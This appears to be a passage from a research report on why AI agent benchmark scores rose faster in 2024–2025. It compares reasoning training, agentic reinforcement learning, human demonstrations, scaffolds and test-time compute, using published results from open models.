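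The best way to link benchmarks would be to run the same small group of agents on every new benchmark and revision, keeping each agent's model, scaffold and step limit fixed. Open-weight models would suit this because nobody can withdraw or silently update them. The group would need both weak and strong agents, so that some scored between 10% and 90% on both the old test and the new one.

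## Separating reasoning, agent training and other causes

Between early 2024 and mid-2025, labs trained models to reason at length, trained them on agent tasks, collected demonstrations of people using computers, rewrote their scaffolds and let agents run for longer. Any of these changes could have sped up progress on agent benchmarks. Experiments on open models show that most of these changes raise scores, often by similar amounts. The experiments provide much less evidence about which one changed the pace of progress.

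### What each cause predicts

For a lasting speed-up rather than a one-time jump, labs must keep increasing some input faster than before, such as the amount of reinforcement learning or the number of steps per task.

The possible causes also predict different patterns in the scores.

| Possible cause | When scores should rise | Where they should rise most |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | From September 2024, as each lab releases reasoning models | Tasks that need planning, including kinds that labs didn't train agents on |
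| Agentic reinforcement learning | From about January 2025 | Tasks similar to the training tasks |
| Imitation of demonstrations | Whenever a lab obtains better examples | Software and websites similar to those in the examples |
| Better scaffolds | At any time, including for old models tested again | Benchmarks with public tasks that developers can tune for |
| Better vision and clicking | From October 2024 | Tasks that rely on screenshots |
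| More test-time compute | As step and token limits rise | Long tasks, and only at the higher limits |

Better vision can't explain the gains across agent benchmarks in general, because scores also rose quickly on τ-bench, which has no screenshots. Reasoning also can't explain the gains in late 2024 from the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet or from WebArena agents running on GPT-4 Turbo.

### Did the faster trend begin too early?

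The faster trend seems to have started before reasoning models existed, which is one argument against them as the cause. A bent line fitted to METR's time horizons can put the bend in February or March 2024, more than six months before o1-preview. In that fit, several models that don't reason at length lie on the steeper segment. Training on human preferences is an even weaker explanation, because OpenAI was already using it in 2022. A secret technique is also unlikely, since anything important enough to change the trend permanently would probably have become widely known.

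The date of a bend is hard to estimate. When an analyst refits the line many times, leaving out some of the models at random, the median date is late April 2024, and 90% of the dates fall between the start of 2023 and mid-May 2024. That whole range comes before o1-preview. But as with the capabilities index, a one-time jump in September could produce an apparent bend in spring, and leaving out models doesn't test for that. The date also depends on which models are included, since Epoch AI's fit to METR's data put the bend in October.

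Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models avoids the early bend and describes the data well. This is only weak evidence that reasoning caused the speedup, because Epoch AI cautions that other changes arrived at the same time.

A third possibility is that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks began to matter before labs used it to produce long written reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at software engineering for a model without such reasoning, and it matched o1 on some of those tasks. Some people therefore suspected that Anthropic had trained it with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. If they were right, an early speedup in benchmark progress would be evidence that reinforcement learning mattered more than long reasoning. But labs may also have improved their training data around the same time, by filtering it better or adding more software engineering,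 which would explain an early speedup equally well.

The timing rules out very little, because the date of the speedup is uncertain across a range of more than a year and most of the rival causes could have started in that range. Even a firm date wouldn't show when agents that browse the web or operate a desktop began to improve faster, since METR's tasks don't test those skills.

### The same model before and after reinforcement learning

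Open models allow a more direct test because their developers sometimes publish scores from successive stages of training. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce recorded attempts at tasks, known as trajectories. They then apply reinforcement learning, and the difference between the scores before and after this stage is a rough measure of what it added.

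Li, Zhang and colleagues did this in *WebSailor-V2* (2025) for a web-research agent from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) has similar figures for ByteDance's agent for desktops, websites and phones, and *OS-Helix* (2026) has them for a desktop agent that can also run code. *OpenSeeker-v2* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2026) includes WebLeaper, another web-research agent, in a comparison.

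| Agent | Benchmark | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor-V2 | BrowseComp | 24.4% | 35.3% | 10.9 | 0.53 |
| WebLeaper | BrowseComp | 27.7% | 38.8% | 11.1 | 0.50 |
| UI-TARS-2 | Online-Mind2Web | 83.7% | 88.2% | 4.5 | 0.38 |
| UI-TARS-2 | AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 64.6% | 73.3% | 8.7 | 0.41 |
| UI-TARS-2 | OSWorld | 43.0% | 47.5% | 4.5 | 0.18 |
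| OS-Helix | OSWorld | 62.8% | 66.4% | 3.7 | 0.16 |

Reinforcement learning raised scores every time. The records on BrowseComp and OSWorld have both risen by about 1.8 log-odds units a year, so the gains from reinforcement learning equal a little over three months of frontier progress on BrowseComp and about five weeks on OSWorld. They are useful but too small to explain most of the progress in 2025. Any one of UI-TARS-2's three gains could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all three are.

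The comparison probably understates what reinforcement learning contributed to UI-TARS-2. ByteDance trained the agent in cycles. After each round of reinforcement learning, the new model attempted more tasks, and ByteDance added its successful attempts to the supervised training data for the next round. The 43.0% "before" score on OSWorld therefore includes some gains from earlier reinforcement learning.

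On GAIA and another of the easier benchmarks, reinforcement learning clearly raised WebSailor-V2's success rate on a single attempt but barely changed how often it succeeded at least once in three attempts. Li and colleagues conclude that the training mostly made the agent more reliable on questions it could already answer. On BrowseComp both rates rose, so there the agent also learned to answer questions it couldn't answer before.

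As UI-TARS-2 improved through reinforcement learning on websites, it wrote steadily less before each action, and on general website tasks it also took fewer steps. ByteDance suggests that once the model can predict the right click, further reasoning helps little. For this kind of work, agent training and long reasoning seem to be separate causes of progress, even if labs often combine them.

### Does agent training help only on similar tasks?

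If reinforcement learning mainly improves a model on the tasks it was trained on, benchmark scores will rise faster than general ability. *ComputerSD* (2026) reports a result of this kind. Standard reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 40.5% to 48.2% on the types of OSWorld task it was trained on, while its score on the other types went from 23.0% to 21.6%. The small drop could be chance, but there was no sign of a benefit on those other types. However, the same model improved from 19.2% to 23.3% on a Windows benchmark.

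Other results are more encouraging. UI-TARS-2 practised mostly in a browser and still improved on desktop and phone tasks. *OS-Helix* reports that removing all supervised examples from OSWorld's nine application areas cut the desktop data from about 31,000 samples to 17,000 but lowered the score only from 62.75% to 62.31%. Practice on the same applications evidently wasn't essential, although general desktop practice may have been.

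Li and colleagues also trained WebSailor-V2 directly on BrowseComp's test questions, and it did much worse than when trained on their synthetic questions. They suspect that the test set is too small and irregular to learn from. An agent can therefore score well on BrowseComp without training on its test questions. However, the synthetic questions were designed to resemble BrowseComp's, with vague clues in place of names and dates, so the agent still practised the skill that the benchmark measures.

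### What demonstrations can do alone

OpenSeeker-v2 is the best evidence that an agent can do well without agentic reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues trained it using only supervised training on 10,600 trajectories, and it scored 46.0% on BrowseComp. Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent of the same size that was also trained with reinforcement learning, scored 43.4%, according to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025). The gap could be due to chance, but the two agents perform at a similar level.

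The quality of the demonstrations made a large difference. The next table compares three sets of similar size. The result for WebSailor-V2's data comes from *OpenSeeker* (2026), the first version of the project.

| Training data | Trajectories | BrowseComp score after supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| WebSailor-V2's data | 10,000 | 24.5% |
| OpenSeeker | 11,700 | 29.5% |
| OpenSeeker-v2 | 10,600 | 46.0% |

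Between the first row and the last, the score rises by almost 1.0 log-odds unit, about twice what reinforcement learning added to WebSailor-V2. Du and colleagues built harder questions from larger webs of linked facts, gave the agent more tools and discarded trajectories with too few steps. The remaining trajectories averaged 65 steps, compared with 47 in the first version. Because the tools changed along with the data, the data may not account for the whole gain.

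OpenSeeker-v2 skipped reinforcement learning on agent tasks, but it started from a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that was already a reasoning model and had been through reinforcement learning. Its results therefore don't show that reinforcement learning was unnecessary. It could also make up to 200 tool calls and take in 256,000 tokens, compared with 128 calls and 128,000 tokens for Tongyi DeepResearch. These higher limits might account for its small lead.

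For the first WebSailor agent's demonstrations, Li, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *WebSailor*, collected successful searches by open reasoning models and had another model rewrite the long thoughts between actions as short ones. An agent trained on such examples gets some of the benefit of the reasoning training those models received. This is a good way to catch up with stronger agents, but a lab that already has the best agent must get its examples from people or from its own agent's successful attempts. OpenSeeker-v2, released in May 2026, still scored below the 51.5% that OpenAI's deep research had reached fifteen months earlier, though deep research probably used a much larger model.

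Human demonstrations mattered more for desktop agents. In July 2025, XLANG Lab examined UI-TARS and OpenCUA, then the most successful desktop agents with public technical details, and attributed their success mainly to large collections of human demonstrations. ByteDance continued this approach with UI-TARS-2, installing recording software on annotators' own computers and asking them to think aloud while they worked. Other annotators supervised the agent live, accepting its proposed action or replacing it with a better one. XLANG Lab's conclusion covers only agents whose developers published their methods, so it may not hold for OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

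### Why it is hard to divide the credit

Supervised training and reinforcement learning depend on each other. Reinforcement learning can reward a success only after one happens, and a weak agent may never succeed. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a task on each attempt, eight attempts per task will produce a success on fewer than 1% of tasks. If supervised training first raises that chance to 10%, eight attempts will produce a success on 57% of tasks, and the model will have much more to learn from.

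Li and colleagues tested this by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen-2.5-32B with and without a first stage of supervised training. For their agents, this stage used just over 2,000 examples. The model that skipped it improved more during reinforcement learning, but ended well behind the other and made far fewer tool calls. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) also reports that removing the initial supervised training hurt performance more than removing any other part of the training recipe that the researchers tested this way.

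OS-Helix reports that reinforcement learning raised its OSWorld score by 1.7 points on its own and by 3.7 points after supervised training. The contribution of reinforcement learning therefore has no single correct value, because it depends on the training that came before.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always need a supervised start. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), it raised an agent's success rate on OSWorld from 28.3% to 43.2% without one, probably because the starting model already succeeded fairly often. The rewards came from another AI model that judged the attempts, and training was inconsistent until the researchers corrected for the judge's errors.

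Agent training can also begin earlier, during pre-training. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* that ordinary models have to learn to act as agents and to imitate experts at the same time, and that these goals conflict. They added a stage of pre-training on agent data, and the resulting agent scored 39.9% on BrowseComp. Tongyi DeepResearch also had this stage, and both agents scored higher than WebSailor-V2, which scored 35.3%. This is weak evidence for the extra stage because the three projects also differed in other ways.

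### Agent training without long reasoning

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the experiment that comes closest to separating agent training from reasoning. After supervised training, the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its model with reinforcement learning only on synthetic agent tasks, with long reasoning turned off. Scores improved substantially on τ²-bench and on MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark, two tests in which agents use outside services through a standard interface. Agent training can therefore raise scores without long reasoning.

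A related model received reinforcement learning only on search and programming tasks and didn't improve on these three benchmarks. The variety of training tasks seems to matter a good deal, which fits the prediction that scores rise most on tasks similar to those used in training.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of reasoning training from those of agent training. DeepSeek had trained specialist models with reinforcement learning, some of them on mathematics and logic, and used their answers to train the main model. The experiment's starting model therefore probably already had some of the benefits of reasoning training.

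DeepSeek also tested the finished model with reasoning turned on and off.

| Benchmark | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 77.2% | 80.3% | 0.19 |
| MCP-Universe | 38.6% | 45.9% | 0.30 |
| Tool-Decathlon | 25.6% | 35.2% | 0.46 |
| MCP-Mark | 26.5% | 38.0% | 0.53 |

Reasoning helped on all four benchmarks, and more where the model scored lower. The gains are about as large as those from reinforcement learning on open agents. But these gains reflect only the benefit of writing out reasoning during the task. Reasoning training may also have improved the model's answers when it doesn't reason at length, so its full effect could be larger.

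DeepSeek-R1 is the opposite case, a reasoning model with little or no agent training. In Li and colleagues' tests for the first WebSailor, it scored 2.0% on BrowseComp without tools and 9.5% with a browser. GPT-4o scored 1.9% with browsing, although OpenAI's selection of questions had lowered that score. WebSailor-72B, which Li and colleagues built from a model without reasoning training, scored 12.0%. Reasoning alone and browsing training alone thus led to similar scores, far below the 51.5% of deep research, which had both.

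OSWorld has a similar comparison. XLANG Lab points out that OpenAI hadn't trained o3 specifically for computer use, yet o3 did very well once a separate model handled the clicking. When both used the same clicking model, o3 beat GPT-4o by 0.7 log-odds units at 15 steps and 0.9 at 100. This is good evidence that something in o3's training carried over to desktop work. It may have been reasoning, but o3 was also newer and had learned to use other tools.

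### Scaffolds, tools and larger budgets

Changes outside the model often had larger effects than reinforcement learning. XLANG Lab lists o3 at 53.1% on OSWorld with a scaffold called GTA1 and 56.0% with Agent S2.5, compared with at most 23% on its own. These scaffolds include separately trained models for clicking, so they combine better software with better vision.

The choice of tools can matter just as much. UI-TARS-2 scored 7.0% on BrowseComp when it could only look at the screen and click. With access to a terminal and other tools, it scored 29.6%, a gain of 1.7 log-odds units. *OS-Wizard* (2026) found that including code in the training data also helped. A model trained on 20,000 samples that mixed clicking and code solved 55.0% of a set of scientific software tasks, while one trained on the same number of samples without code solved 26.6%. Some progress in "computer use" may therefore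 come from agents that write code instead of using the screen.

Larger budgets had effects of a similar size on BrowseComp:

- WebSailor-V2 scored about 16% when it could take in 32,000 tokens and 35.3% with 128,000, a gain of 1.1 log-odds units.
- DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 51.4% to 67.6%, or 0.7 units, when it could clear old tool results from its memory and continue searching.
- Tongyi DeepResearch rose from 43.4% to 58.3%, or 0.6 units, when several copies searched in parallel and another model combined their reports.

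Training can also affect how much an agent gains from a larger budget. A higher limit helps only if the agent keeps working productively, which training can teach it to do. UI-TARS-2 learned to finish tasks in fewer steps, but its OSWorld score still rose when ByteDance allowed it more steps. Some of the benefit of larger budgets in 2025 may therefore have come from better training.

### How much agent training labs do

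Reinforcement learning could explain a lasting speed-up if labs kept increasing its scale quickly. Several developers have published figures on that scale, but the figures measure different things.

| Model or project | Date | Published scale |
|---|---|---|
| WebSailor | July 2025 | 50 training steps |
| UI-TARS-2 | September 2025 | Several thousand virtual machines, with tasks on 690 websites |
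| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | About 85,000 tasks and thousands of training steps |
| Agent World Model | February 2026 | 1,000 synthetic environments, with 1,024 copies running at each step |

The figures in the last row come from *Agent World Model* (2026). They don't give a growth rate, since the projects had very different budgets and one training step can involve many more attempts than another.

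DeepSeek published the most detail. Of its 85,267 agent tasks, 50,275 were web searches, 24,667 were software repairs and 5,908 were problems in mathematics, logic or data science to be solved with code. The remaining 4,417 were general tasks in 1,827 synthetic environments, such as planning a trip under complicated budget rules. An AI agent wrote each general task together with a program to check the answer, then made the task harder in stages. DeepSeek kept only the general tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

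DeepSeek's post-training used more than 10% as much computing power as its pre-training. The lab found that performance kept improving as it put more computing power into reinforcement learning, which is some evidence that the gains could continue. But the 10% also covers training for mathematics, writing and other work, so the amount used to train agents is unknown. The tenfold increase in computing power that OpenAI reported between o1 and o3 has the same limitation, because it covers all reinforcement learning.

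Labs have also automated the creation of training tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a system in which one agent builds an environment, several others attempt the task, and another checks the results for errors and ways to cheat. DeepSeek also turns failures reported by its employees into new training tasks. If such systems make environments cheap to build, labs can expand agent training without hiring proportionally more people.

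However, more environments don't always mean more reinforcement learning. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a project that built environments from 30,000 software interfaces, but developers can use such environments to generate demonstrations instead. Alibaba's Tongyi Lab did this with its synthetic environments, according to *Agent World Model*. To test whether agent training caused a lasting speed-up, researchers would need to know how much computing power each lab used each year for agent attempts and for other reinforcement learning.

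### Which causes have the best evidence?

The next table rates the evidence for each cause. The effects come from different models and benchmarks, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Cause | Typical effect in log-odds | Evidence that it raises scores | Evidence that it sped up progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| More test-time compute | 0.6 to 1.1 | Strong | Moderate, because limits rose in 2025, but few studies hold them constant |
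| Scaffolds and tools | Up to about 2 | Strong | Weak, because they also drove much of the progress in 2024 |
| Demonstrations | Up to 1.0 between data sets | Strong for open models | Weak, because an agent usually needs a better teacher |
| Agentic reinforcement learning | 0.2 to 0.5 | Strong | Moderate, because labs can keep expanding it |
| Reasoning | 0.2 to 0.5 during use, possibly more from training | Strong | Moderate in mathematics and programming, weak for browsing and desktops |
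| Vision and clicking | Large for models that click badly | Strong on desktops | Weak, and irrelevant to text-only tasks |

Agentic reinforcement learning has a fairly small measured effect but is still a plausible cause of a lasting speed-up. The open projects probably used much less of it than the leading labs did, and labs can increase it every year. Scaffolds have larger effects, but developers were already improving them before reasoning models arrived, so scaffolds explain a speed-up only if they began to improve faster.

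A proper experiment would start with one base model whose pre-training data ends before September 2024, to keep out text written by reasoning models. Researchers would give it a small set of human demonstrations and then make four versions. The first would get no further training, the second reinforcement learning on mathematics and logic with long reasoning, the third reinforcement learning on agent tasks without long reasoning, and the fourth both. If their log-odds scores are y₀, y_R, y_A and y_RA, reasoning training alone adds y_R − y₀ and agent training alone adds y_A − y₀. The extra gain from combining them is

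y_RA − y_R − y_A + y₀.

If this extra gain is large, the improvement cannot be attributed to either kind of training alone. Testing every version in two scaffolds and at three step limits would show how much the answer depends on those choices.

This would explain the level of the scores but not their pace, so researchers would also have to repeat the three kinds of reinforcement learning with ten times the computing power. If the gains kept growing, larger training runs could sustain faster progress. If the gains levelled off, that would suggest a one-time jump. The full design needs seven models and 42 tests per benchmark.

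DeepSeek trained a variant of its model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with reinforcement learning on reasoning data alone, but published its results only for mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Running that variant on τ²-bench and the two MCP benchmarks would be an inexpensive first test of how much reasoning training improves performance on agent tasks without agent training.
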